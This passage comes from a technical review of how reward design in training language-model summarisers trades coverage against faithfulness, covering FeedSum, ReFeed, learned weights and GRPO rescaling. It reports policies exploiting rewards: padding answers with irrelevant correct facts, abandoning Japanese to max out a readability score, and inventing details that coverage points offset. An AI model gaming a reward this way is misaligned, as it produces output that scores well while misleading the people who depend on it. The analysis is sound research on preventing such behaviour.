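| Better reader | Coverage | 10 | 87% | 87% |

The last two sentences of the original model's summaries raise coverage by seven points but lower faithfulness by ten. The size of that loss depends on how well the model reads the source, and whether the model writes the extra sentences depends on the reward. When the reward is the sum of the two scores, the model that reads the source better scores higher on both, so training could avoid the trade-off by making the model's sentences more reliable.

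*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) shows something like this conflict in a real summariser. The method leaves the summariser unchanged and selects from its output under a length budget. On Multi-News, a dataset of news articles grouped by story, selection raised the score on MiniCheck, which checks whether the source supports the summary, from 57.6 to 92.3. It also lowered ROUGE-L overlap with the reference summaries from 30.4 to 24.8, while length hardly changed (75 words against 72). Part of the drop in overlap may only reflect different wording.

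### Four ways to grade the same summaries

FeedSum, the dataset behind *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, can be used to test whether training a model to cover more of the source must make it invent more. Song and colleagues had LLMs grade all of its summaries, about 125,000, in four ways. In the first and simplest, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave each summary one overall mark from 1 to 5. In the second, a 70-billion-parameter version did the same. In the third, the larger model gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage and conciseness. In the fourth, it followed FineSurE and calculated three percentages.

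The researchers built 92,000 preference pairs from each set of grades and used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs. An LLM evaluated the trained models on 1,400 documents, and people evaluated them on 70.

| Feedback | Faithfulness (LLM) | Coverage (LLM) | Conciseness (LLM) | Faithfulness (people) | Coverage (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 90.2% | 63.6% |
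| Small grader, one mark | 83.6% | 59.4% | 45.3% | 86.8% | 66.9% |
| Large grader, one mark | 87.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 94.7% | 67.5% |
| Large grader, three marks | 88.9% | 58.1% | 51.6% | 92.5% | 66.4% |
| Large grader, three percentages | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 98.0% | 69.7% |

The small-grader design and the larger-grader design in the row below it used the same question and scale and produced almost the same coverage, but faithfulness was 4.2 points higher with the larger grader according to the LLM and 7.9 points higher according to people. This suggests that the small grader lost faithfulness because it chose worse examples, not because it increased coverage, as its row alone might imply.

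The smaller model's marks were a weak measure of quality. Most summaries got a 3 or a 4, and the marks had a correlation of only 0.36 with human scores. For the larger model, the correlation was 0.47 with its single mark, 0.59 with its three marks and 0.65 with its percentages.

Asking the grader about three aspects was not enough to improve training. With three marks from 1 to 5, the average of the LLM's three evaluation scores was the same as with one mark, and coverage was slightly lower than before training. One reason may be that many pairs taught the policy little more than to write like an LLM. Three of FeedSum's 13 summarisers are older models, such as BART, that are not LLMs, and they wrote 81% of the rejected summaries when the grader gave three marks. With percentages, they wrote only 31%, and most pairs compared one LLM's summary with another's.

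The average of the three percentages is also stricter about invention than the sum of coverage and faithfulness, because an invented sentence in the calculation above matches no key fact and so lowers conciseness too. For a summary of four supported, concise sentences and a source with ten key facts, the break-even probability rises from 67% to 80%. DPO trains the model on preference pairs and does not maximise the average directly, so this figure is only a rough guide to the pressure on the model.

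Song and colleagues released the models trained on these percentages as SummLlama3. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on all three scores, which shows that training can increase coverage without reducing faithfulness. The average share of new words and phrases in its summaries barely changed, from 69.6% before training to 69.1% after, so the gains did not come from more copying.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same 70-billion-parameter model graded the training summaries and evaluated the results. When GPT-4o evaluated the results instead, the gain in faithfulness fell from 6.7 points to 3.7, while the gain in coverage rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The human ratings support a real gain in both, though the sample was small.

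The pattern also appeared with Gemma, a weaker model with 2 billion parameters. Training on a single mark from the small grader raised its coverage by 1.2 points but lowered its faithfulness by 5.1 points. Training on percentages from the larger grader raised coverage by 3.5 points and faithfulness by 5.5 points.

### Training on one aspect at a time

Song and colleagues also trained models on pairs selected for a single aspect, using the same detailed grades. These runs test a coverage reward directly, which the ROUGE and topic-matching experiments did not.

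| Aspect used to select pairs | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Coverage | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training on coverage lowered faithfulness slightly, by 1.8 points, while coverage rose by 5.7. Nobody rated these single-aspect models by hand, and 1.8 points is a small difference for an automatic measure. Still, this result is better evidence of a link between coverage rewards and hallucination than the earlier studies provided.

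Training on faithfulness lowered coverage by only 0.6 points, with no sign of the two-token summaries that Pang and colleagues obtained. The training method may explain the difference. The summaries in FeedSum came from 13 working summarisers, so DPO gave the policy few near-empty examples to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy can generate near-empty summaries and be rewarded for them. Conciseness rose by 23.6 points, perhaps because many unfaithful sentences were also unimportant. The salience gains under Roit and colleagues' entailment reward may have a similar cause.

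Training on preferences about factual consistency alone can still make summaries worse in other ways. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compared a model trained this way with one trained only to imitate human-written summaries. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries on factuality, informativeness, coherence and legibility, and preferred the second model's. The researchers suspect that the first model's summaries were less fluent or less informative, but can't tell which because GPT-4o-mini gave only an overall verdict.

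The largest conflict in FeedSum was between conciseness and coverage. Training on conciseness alone lowered coverage by nine points, while training on coverage lowered faithfulness by a fifth as much.

Combining the aspects before training worked better than combining the models afterwards. When Song and colleagues averaged the weights that the three single-aspect runs had added to the original model, the result scored 90.2% for faithfulness, 60.8% for coverage and 59.1% for conciseness. The model trained on the average of the three aspects scored higher on all three.

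### The training method matters too

Good feedback did not protect faithfulness under every training method. For PPO, the team first trained a reward model on the same 92,000 pairs. This model only approximated the larger grader, with a correlation of 0.78 between their scores, and training against it lowered faithfulness to 84.2%, coverage to 55.8% and conciseness to 42.6%.

Another method, KTO, learns from individual summaries labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. It raised conciseness to 78.8% and coverage to 59.3%, but faithfulness fell to 80.9%. The average of the three was 73.0%, almost the same as DPO's 73.5%, even though faithfulness was 12 points lower.

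Training a model to imitate the FeedSum summary with the best coverage for each document raised coverage by 1.4 points and faithfulness by 0.7. But the model also copied more, with the share of new words and phrases falling from 69.6% to 59.4%, and copying tends to raise faithfulness without improving the model's comprehension of the source. Imitating the human-written reference summaries gave much worse results, with faithfulness falling to 77.4% and coverage to 49.6%.

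### Revising a summary

A model can also improve a finished summary. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a document, a summary of it and a list of the summary's faults. The same model had drawn up the list, which could include unfaithful sentences, missing key facts and sentences without important content. The model then explained how to fix the faults and rewrote the summary.

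In the first four rows below, the model had no extra training for this task, so the differences between them come from the feedback and the instructions. GPT-4o scored the results.

| Revision | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.0% | 46.4% | 76.4% |
| For faithfulness | 80.7% | 45.9% | 80.4% |
| For coverage | 80.4% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| For all three, in one step | 80.1% | 56.0% | 83.6% |
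| For all three, after training (ReFeed) | 82.7% | 60.0% | 83.4% |

Revising for coverage alone raised coverage by almost 16 points, and faithfulness rose as well. The break-even calculation suggests this happened because only 78% of the original sentences were supported, so new sentences had to be supported only slightly more often to raise that share. The feedback also named the missing facts, which makes correct sentences much easier to write.

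Part of this result depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the result was less favourable, but revising for coverage still raised coverage by 14.3 points and lowered faithfulness by only 0.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant. However, the revision used a list of missing facts, which a summariser writing from scratch does not have, and the list may also make the coverage test easier to pass.

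Revising a summary for faithfulness can remove too much. If one phrase in a sentence is wrong, deleting the whole sentence fixes the error but also loses any key facts in it, whereas replacing only the phrase keeps them. DCR and ACUEval, two earlier revision methods that aim only at faithfulness, raised faithfulness by about three points here but lowered coverage by 3.6 and 2.6 points respectively.

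When the model handled one aspect at a time and started afresh at each step, average coverage varied by 7.9 points depending on which aspect came last. Giving the model all the feedback together reduced this variation to 1.5 points.

To train ReFeed, Yun and colleagues collected worked examples from a larger reasoning model. They showed this model the best available summary of each document and told it to weigh the aspects against one another and reject mistaken feedback. They kept an example only if the revised summary was better on every aspect, fully faithful, and at least 50% complete and concise. This filter excludes examples in which one aspect improves at the expense of another, which an average score would allow.

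Human annotators, who rated revisions for 15% of the test documents, found larger gains in faithfulness than GPT-4o had. The scores they gave rose from 77.4% to 87.3% for faithfulness and from 42.8% to 54.2% for coverage. They did not rate the revisions made to improve coverage alone, so the result for those revisions relies on the LLM judges.

### Evidence from 2026

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* reuses the FeedSum data with newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It trains one model to write a fuller, more concise or balanced summary on request. SummLlama3, tested for comparison, stayed overly concise even when asked for a fuller summary. Its training had already set the balance between the aspects, and prompting did little to change it.

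Fuller summaries did not need more sentences. Five people compared pairs of the new model's summaries with the same number of sentences, where one was written for a fuller setting than the other. On average, they picked the summary from the fuller setting as more complete 85% of the time. A model can therefore cover more of the source by choosing better facts or fitting more of them into a sentence, which the break-even calculation leaves out.

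The study mainly sets coverage against conciseness and reports that faithfulness stayed high, but one further experiment sets coverage against faithfulness. For a fuller summary, the method ranks candidates by the sum of two scores minus a penalty, $\delta$ times the amount by which the other score exceeds coverage. With faithfulness as the other score, this becomes

$$(1+\delta)\,\text{coverage}+(1-\delta)\,\text{faithfulness}$$

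If $\delta$ were 0.5, coverage would count three times as much as faithfulness, and the break-even probability for the four-sentence summary would fall from 67% to 40%. Guessing would then increase the model's expected reward when a complete summary is requested.

Jeong and colleagues tested their warning that a coverage-like reward encourages hallucination. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary, limited to 500 tokens for scientific papers and 1,024 for chats. One version combined a reward for success at the final task with the reward for predicting later answers. The full version added the grounding reward, which compares the probability of each word in the summary with and without the text the model has just read. An invented claim is no more probable with that text than without it, so it adds nothing to this reward. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into single claims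 and checked them.

| Reward | Papers: supported claims | Papers: contradicted | Chats: supported claims | Chats: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.0 | 0.50% | 18.7 | 11.04% |
| Task | 47.3 | 0.65% | 23.1 | 7.04% |
| Task and prediction | 49.9 | 0.56% | 22.0 | 6.48% |
| Task, prediction and grounding | 54.0 | 1.06% | 40.3 | 4.27% |

Without the grounding reward, summaries of papers contained about 50% more supported claims than before training, and the contradiction rate hardly changed. In chats, where the model had to infer what a user wanted, the contradiction rate fell by about 40%. The predicted rise in hallucination did not appear, possibly because the task reward discouraged misleading claims. Adding the grounding reward helped further in chats and almost doubled the number of supported claims. In summaries of papers, however, contradictions rose to about 1% of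 claims with the grounding reward.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) also reports better faithfulness in dialogue summarisation after GRPO with a joint reward for coverage, faithfulness and conciseness, with ROUGE scores about the same as those of strong baselines. Before GRPO, the model learns to reason about dialogues from a stronger model's examples, so the reward may account for only part of the improvement.

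### How much of the conflict comes from the reward?

In a rough comparison using FeedSum's results, changing the feedback raised faithfulness about five times as much as using a larger model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, switching from the small grader's single mark to the larger grader's percentages raised faithfulness by 9.5 points and coverage by 2.0. Keeping the percentages but switching to the 70-billion-parameter model raised faithfulness by a further 1.9 points and coverage by 1.8.

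Reading ability was not the main limit on the smaller model's faithfulness. Before training, its faithfulness was 6.7 points below the larger model's. After training on the percentages, it matched the untrained larger model's faithfulness of 93.1% and had slightly better coverage. Ladhak and colleagues found something similar in their headline experiment, where the summarisers could already write faithful candidates and the difficulty was selecting them.

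Coverage barely moved in either comparison, partly because of how FeedSum measures it. An LLM extracts the key facts from one human-written summary, and these summaries average fewer than seven words for the how-to articles. A model can report other important facts accurately and get no credit for them, so low coverage does not always mean the model failed to understand the source.

Coverage and faithfulness still conflict somewhat even with good feedback. The model trained on coverage alone scored 2.6 points higher on coverage and 8.5 points lower on faithfulness than the one trained on all three aspects. The 8.5 points are an upper estimate of the faithfulness that must be lost to gain the extra coverage, because training on the coverage-only pairs did not reward the model for keeping its additional claims accurate.

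## Can the scores for several aspects simply be added up?

The best FeedSum models learned from an average of faithfulness, coverage and conciseness, but that average was used only to pick the better of two finished summaries. In reinforcement learning, the policy can search for new ways to raise the total, and a large gain on one aspect can offset a loss on another. A developer who adds up scores also has to decide how much each one counts, even if the decision is to weight them equally.

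### Seven scores for summaries of product reviews

A 2024 experiment compared equal weights with learned ones. The task was to condense online reviews of a product, typically about 13 of them, into one summary. Mistral-7B, an LLM with 7 billion parameters, gave each summary seven scores from 0 to 5:

- product-aspect coverage, for mentioning every product aspect that the reviews discuss
- opinion coverage, for including all the reviewers' opinions
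- opinion faithfulness, for reporting those opinions correctly (calling reviewers unhappy with a battery they liked would lower it)
- freedom from hallucination, for staying factual with respect to the reviews
- relevance to the product
- conciseness, for being complete without a phrase to spare
- correct language

The simplest reward is the average of the seven aspect scores. Suppose a summary of headphone reviews mentions more features and opinions than a rival summary, and so scores two points higher on each of the two coverage aspects. It also invents a waterproof casing and loses three points for hallucination, but its total is still one point higher.

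The list of features also affects how much each quality counts. Two of the seven scores measure coverage, and conciseness partly measures it too because it requires a complete summary. Splitting a quality into two scores doubles its weight in the average, even if the developer did not intend this.

The alternative was a small neural network that combines the seven scores into one reward. Three experts in summarising reviews compared pairs of summaries, and the network learned from 940 comparisons to give the preferred summary a higher reward. The Reddit experiment used many times more comparisons, but a network that only combines seven numbers has far less to learn than a reward model that processes whole texts.

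To find out what the network had learned, the researchers raised and lowered each score by 0.1 while keeping the other six constant, and measured how much the reward changed. Freedom from hallucination had the most influence, but opinion faithfulness and product-aspect coverage also mattered. The experts also said that hallucination was their main reason for rejecting a summary.

The ratings of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers depended much less on such errors than the experts' choices did. The experts knew the task well and had only about 640 words of reviews to check, which probably made invented details easier to catch. They still tended to choose the longer summary. The summaries they preferred averaged 85 words, and the ones they rejected averaged 67.

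### How much did the learned weights help?

The researchers trained BART-Large, an older summariser, with each reward. Mistral-7B then scored the results on three sets of reviews.

| Reviews | Reward | Product-aspect coverage | Opinion faithfulness | Freedom from hallucination | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Plain average | 3.56 | 3.91 | 3.99 | 79.9 |
| Amazon | Learned | 3.60 | 3.95 | 4.07 | 73.5 |
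| Flipkart | Plain average | 3.56 | 4.13 | 4.26 | 71.6 |
| Flipkart | Learned | 3.63 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 68.6 |
| Oposum+ | Plain average | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.52 | 99.8 |
| Oposum+ | Learned | 3.54 | 3.50 | 3.68 | 68.6 |

The learned reward scored higher throughout this table, but only slightly. The researchers call hallucination its clearest advantage, yet the gaps are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 on a five-point scale, and the margins printed around the two Amazon averages are 0.43 and 0.48. The largest gap was on Oposum+, where the learned reward's summaries were almost a third shorter, so part of it may just reflect fewer claims. Even this explanation is uncertain, because the paper gives exactly the same average length for Flipkart and Oposum+, and one of the two may be a copying error.

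A bigger problem, as with FeedSum, is that the same model, here Mistral-7B, supplied both the training scores and the evaluation.

The hallucination score may also be unreliable. The reference summaries for Oposum+ consist of sentences copied from the reviews, so they should contain almost no invented material. Yet Mistral-7B gave them 3.21 out of 5, less than it gave the summaries from either trained model. Copied sentences can mislead out of context, but that probably doesn't explain such a low score.

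Human judgements are more informative here. A separate group of three experts ranked summaries of the Amazon products without knowing which model had written them. Summaries from the model trained with the learned reward beat those from the model trained with the plain average 46% of the time and lost 31% of the time. The percentages move in steps of about three points, which suggests roughly 32 products and a lead of about five. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two models were almost level on Amazon and Oposum+ (46% wins and 44% losses for the learned reward on both), but the learned reward had a clear lead on Flipkart (54% and 30%). The learned weights probably helped, but much less than the choice of grader did in FeedSum.

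In one printed example, a reviewer of a pair of boots complains that the makers "used to make them better" and that an older pair was of much higher quality. The researchers marked the learned reward's summary as the only one of four without hallucinated or repeated text, but it still contains an error. It mentions disappointment with "the lack of improved quality in recent years", whereas the reviewer said that quality had declined.

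### A new term for each loophole

Newer reward designs still add scores, and they often include a new term because a policy exploited the earlier ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long factual answers. Unlike summarisation, this task has no source text. An automatic checker splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence.

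Rewarding only precision, the share of claims that are supported, made the answers shorter and less detailed. Rewarding detail as well let the model raise its score with correct facts that did not answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

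Their final reward therefore has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $B$ is 1 if an LLM prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The three terms have different scales. The first stays below 1, the second has no upper limit, and the third is either 0 or 1. Before weighting, the second term is 2.4 for ten supported claims and 3.9 for fifty. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less than the one before, but the weight still determines whether padding raises the total score.

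An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision term of 0.91 and a detail term of 2.40 before weighting. For an equally relevant answer with thirty claims, twenty of them supported, the precision term falls to 0.65 and the detail term rises to 3.04. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.41, the second answer gets the higher reward, although a third of its claims are unsupported.

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but that change alone discourages one-claim answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores only 0.5 for precision, while an answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 0.9.

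On average across six sets of questions, the complete method lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of supported claims by 23%, and an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. The researchers trained with a faster version of their checker, VeriScore, and evaluated with the original. They call this partial evidence that the model did not merely overfit to one judge. But both versions extract and check claims in the same way, so a weakness in that process would affect both.

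*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a sum with more terms, combining factual rewards, a preference reward model's score for readability and general quality, a reward for the correct format and a penalty for length. These terms can work against each other. If the preference model favours longer answers, as the Reddit reward model did, the length penalty has to cancel that effect as well as discourage ordinary padding.

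### Weights made for another job

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, explain their weights unusually clearly. Their model reads the internal activations of an LLM and lists the instructions that the LLM is following, including any that an attacker has hidden in its input. The output is a list of instructions and not a summary, but the reward faces the same choice between completeness and invention:

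$$R=1.0\times\text{coverage}-0.4\times\text{hallucination rate}-P$$

Coverage is the share of the true instructions that appear in the list, the hallucination rate is the share of listed items without support, and $P$ is a length penalty. The penalty is zero if the list has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many items as there are true instructions, and it grows by 0.15 for each item above or below that range. With ten instructions, a list of 5 to 15 items has no penalty, while a list of 3 or 17 items has a penalty of 0.30.

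The upper limit discourages the model from padding its list with paraphrases of instructions it has already found. The lower limit discourages it from packing many instructions into one item to reduce the risk of a hallucination penalty. Packing instructions this way is similar to putting all the invented details in the embellished Harwick summary into one sentence.

The penalty also shows how hard it is to find one weight that suits every input. Recovering one more instruction raises coverage by 0.25 if there are four instructions, but by only 0.05 if there are twenty. An extra item beyond the limit lowers the reward by 0.15 in both cases. Once a list has reached the limit, adding a missing instruction can therefore raise the reward for a short set of instructions and lower it for a long one.

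Gressel and colleagues give coverage more weight because nobody notices a hidden instruction that the list leaves out, whereas an auditor can see an invented one. This reasoning does not apply to news summaries, where readers easily miss invented claims.

Without the length penalty, the weighted scores for the three Harwick summaries are 0.20 for the thin one, 0.80 for the embellished one and 0.70 for the balanced one. The embellished summary scores highest even though half its sentences contain inventions. The balanced summary would come first only if the weight on hallucination exceeded 0.6. A low weight also means that a guess can raise the expected score with a smaller chance of being right.

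PRISM's average reward was 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the strongest earlier method. This is good evidence that training raised the reward, but not that 1.0 and 0.4 are the right weights, because the reward used to compare the methods is calculated with those same weights.

### Why a small weight can have a large effect

*SUMONE*, the summariser for the working history of AI agents, has a simpler sum of precision, recall and a length cost:

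$$R=\text{precision}+\text{recall}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{summary length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

Precision and recall together range from 0 to 2, while the length penalty can never exceed 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Even a small increase in this penalty affected the results. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.2 lowered the score on LongMemEval-S, a test with questions about long conversations, from 0.47 to 0.38, and the score on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, from 0.48 to 0.45. The researchers report that summaries also lost useful information under a still stronger penalty, and were needlessly long when $\lambda$ was 0.01.

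GRPO responds only to differences between summaries of the same history. Suppose one candidate scores 1.20 for precision plus recall and uses half the permitted length, while another scores 1.22 and uses 90% of it. If the weight on the length penalty, $\lambda$, is 0.01, the longer summary gets the higher reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shorter one gets the higher reward (1.15 against 1.13), because the candidates differ much more in length than in quality.

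Each score's influence on training depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, which is how much it varies among candidate summaries of the same source. Suppose faithfulness has a standard deviation of 2 points and coverage has one of 20. A developer who cares most about faithfulness might give it three times the weight. Its contribution then has a standard deviation of 6, against 20 for coverage. If the two scores vary independently, faithfulness accounts for about 8% of the variance in the total, although it has three-quarters of the weight. GRPO's rescaling doesn't correct this because it applies to the total, after the scores have been added.

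Random errors also add to the spread of a checker's scores. An unreliable support checker that gives similar summaries very different marks can therefore have more influence on the total than a reliable one, purely because of noise.

The spread also changes during training. Chen and colleagues' relevance term has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers beat the reference, but only 0.22 when 95% do, so the same weight then has less than half its former influence. This is reasonable when the model has nearly reached the goal, but the spread also vanishes when every candidate has the same fault. If all the sampled summaries of the Harwick item mention a new café, they all lose the same amount for it, and training doesn't discourage the invention however large the weight on faithfulness is.

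Replacing the sum with one overall judgement does not necessarily help. The SUMONE researchers also trained a version with the same training data and length control, but with a reward from an LLM that judged the summary directly.

| Training | DeepSearchQA | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Direct judgement of the summary | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Precision and recall of the reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.47 |

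Direct judgement improved web research but made the model worse at preserving facts from conversations. The reconstruction reward improved both, probably because it tests whether another model can recover specific content and so depends less on the judge's general impression. These tests measure how useful the summaries are to another model, not how many of a summary's sentences the source supports.

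### Learning weights from human-written summaries

Learned weights can correct for differences in scale and spread because they depend on which summaries people prefer or write. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, learned such weights without any comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour, here human-written reference summaries, and infers a reward that would explain them.

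Their reward is a weighted sum of four scores: ROUGE-L, novelty (how many of the summary's word sequences are new), word overlap with the source, and compression (the length of the article relative to the summary). They assume that the probability of a summary is proportional to $e^{R}$, so that people are more likely to write summaries with a high reward, and look for the weights that make the references most probable. Each update changes the weight $w_j$ of score $C_j$ in proportion to

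$$\text{average }C_j\text{ of the references}-\text{average }C_j\text{ of the model's summaries}$$

where the second average counts summaries more heavily if the current reward favours them. A weight rises when people's summaries score higher than the model's and falls when they score lower. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the summariser.

This corrects one fault of fixed weights, because the reward can adjust as the summariser changes. In the experiments, all four weights started equal. The weights on ROUGE-L and novelty stayed positive, while the weight on word overlap gradually declined. The model's summaries already shared more words with the articles than the references did, so a further incentive to copy was unnecessary.

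In one case, learned weights gave a much higher score than equal weights. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART-Large scored 44.19 on ROUGE-1 after imitation, 44.81 after training on ROUGE, 41.47 after training on the four scores with equal weights, and 46.12 with learned weights. Adding three reasonable scores to ROUGE without adjusting their weights therefore gave the model a lower ROUGE-1 score than imitation alone.

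Fu and colleagues did not include faithfulness among the four scores, but they measured it afterwards with FactCC, a classifier that estimates whether an article supports a summary. These are their results for a smaller version of BART on the same articles:

| Summaries | Novelty | Word overlap | Supported (FactCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.1 | 99.2 | 82.7 |
| ROUGE reward | 26.0 | 98.8 | 75.1 |
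| Learned weights | 58.8 | 96.7 | 57.2 |
| Human-written references | 78.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 |

The learned weights made the summaries more like the references in every column, including the last, where support fell by 25 points compared with imitation. Fu and colleagues treat closeness to the references as the goal, so by their standard even this drop counts as an improvement.

Some of the 25-point drop in FactCC on the news articles may come from the classifier, because summaries with more new wording are harder to match to an article. Fu and colleagues report that faithfulness declined more slowly as novelty increased under learned weights than under the other methods. On a set of how-to articles, their model also used more new wording than the imitation-trained one, but FactCC fell only from 92.9 to 92.2. Without a human check, it is hard to say how much of the drop on the news articles reflects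 less faithful summaries.

In the human evaluation, three judges compared 100 pairs of summaries and chose the one more similar to the reference, reading the article only if they needed to. They preferred the summary produced with the learned weights to the one produced with the ROUGE reward in 56% of cases. This does not settle the question, because a summary that repeated an unsupported detail from the reference could have won such a comparison.

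Adding a faithfulness score to the sum might not have helped either. The references scored 41.4 for support and the imitation-trained model scored 82.7, so the update rule would at first lower the weight on faithfulness. If the weight became negative, training would reward unsupported summaries. The problem could also arise elsewhere, because in Roit and colleagues' experiment raters found support for fewer than a quarter of the BBC's opening sentences.

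Expert comparisons are safer in this respect because an expert can reject an unfaithful summary no matter who wrote it. In the product-review experiment, the experts preferred the learned reward's summaries to the Amazon references in 59% of cases and the references in 28%. But the network trained on expert comparisons took only Mistral-7B's seven scores as input. If Mistral-7B gives the same seven scores to an accurate summary and one with an invented detail, no combination of those scores can distinguish them.

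## How can a reward stop one aspect from paying for another's failure?

When a reward adds up several scores, a summary that invents a detail can recover the lost points through better coverage or smoother prose. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rescaling the scores before adding them, by replacing the sum with a stricter rule, and by looking for changes to the model that improve every aspect at once.

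### Rescaling each score

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how a score's spread affects its influence in GRPO. If the scores vary independently and the group of candidates is large, the correlation between a score and the advantage is the score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the earlier example, where the weighted standard deviations were 6 for faithfulness and 20 for coverage, the correlations would be 0.29 for faithfulness and 0.96 for coverage.

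Their remedy is to standardise each score within the group before adding:

$$A=\sum_i\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Both correlations then become 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation by training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to turn English into easily readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the results with the model's translations from before this training.

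| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its answers, a shortened version of the English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same rescaling and then standardise the total across the whole training batch. They mainly argue that GRPO ignores how much better one output is than another. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one output passes both tests and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better output passes only one test. Rescaling each test's reward separately gives advantages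 of 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second. GDPO outperformed GRPO in experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming.

Neither method prevents success on one aspect from offsetting failure on another, though. Suppose one Harwick summary passes a faithfulness test but fails a coverage test, and another does the reverse. Both have the same total, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Separate rescaling gives each summary 0.71 for the test it passes and −0.71 for the one it fails, which also adds up to zero. With equal weights, training still favours neither the faithful summary nor the complete one.

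### Weights that change during training

Rescaling each aspect separately can also amplify noise. Once a model has almost mastered one aspect, the remaining differences between candidates are mostly random, but standardising makes them as large as real differences on another aspect. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), random differences of 0.05 grow to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real improvement on the other score, and the wrong output scores higher.

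SAW recalculates the weights for every training batch. It divides each score's standard deviation by its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and sets the weight to that score's share of the total:

$$w_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}\qquad \mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

A score gets more weight while it still varies a lot relative to its average, and less once it settles. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,560 Reddit posts. Gemini 3 Flash scored the summaries from 0 to 10 for quality and conciseness during training and in the final test on 256 posts.

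| Training | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 7.35 |
| GRPO | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO with SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 |

Rescaling and reweighting each helped, and the combination scored highest. In a separate experiment on tool use, SAW added less than 3% to the time for each training step, while a method that compares the gradients of the different rewards added at least 159%.

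However, the quality score combines accuracy with coverage, so the table doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful. On their own, the instructions to Gemini also stop coverage from making up for some inaccuracies. A summary with a significant hallucination should get only 3 or 4 for quality, however complete it is, while one that misses the post's main conclusion can get 5 or 6.

If faithfulness has a separate score, SAW could give it too little weight. Suppose faithfulness averages 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and coverage averages 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their CVs are 0.02 and 0.40, so faithfulness would get 5% of the weight. That makes sense if the aim is to improve whatever still needs work, but it does little to stop the model from sacrificing some faithfulness for coverage. The weight would rise again only after faithfulness had fallen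 or become more variable. A developer can counteract this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but has to choose those priorities.

### One more sentence under four rules

The simplest alternatives to adding the scores are to multiply them, to reward only the lowest one, or to reward coverage only if the summary contains no invented information. The last is called a gate.

The following comparison extends the earlier break-even calculation and, like it, is an illustration rather than a published result. A summary has four supported sentences, which cover four of the source's ten key facts. The model can add a fifth sentence, which the source supports with probability $p$. As before, a supported sentence adds one key fact and an invented one adds none. The first three columns of numbers show the reward for each possible summary, and the last shows the value $p$ must exceed for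 the fifth sentence to raise the expected reward.

| Rule | Four sentences | Fifth is supported | Fifth is invented | Pays if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
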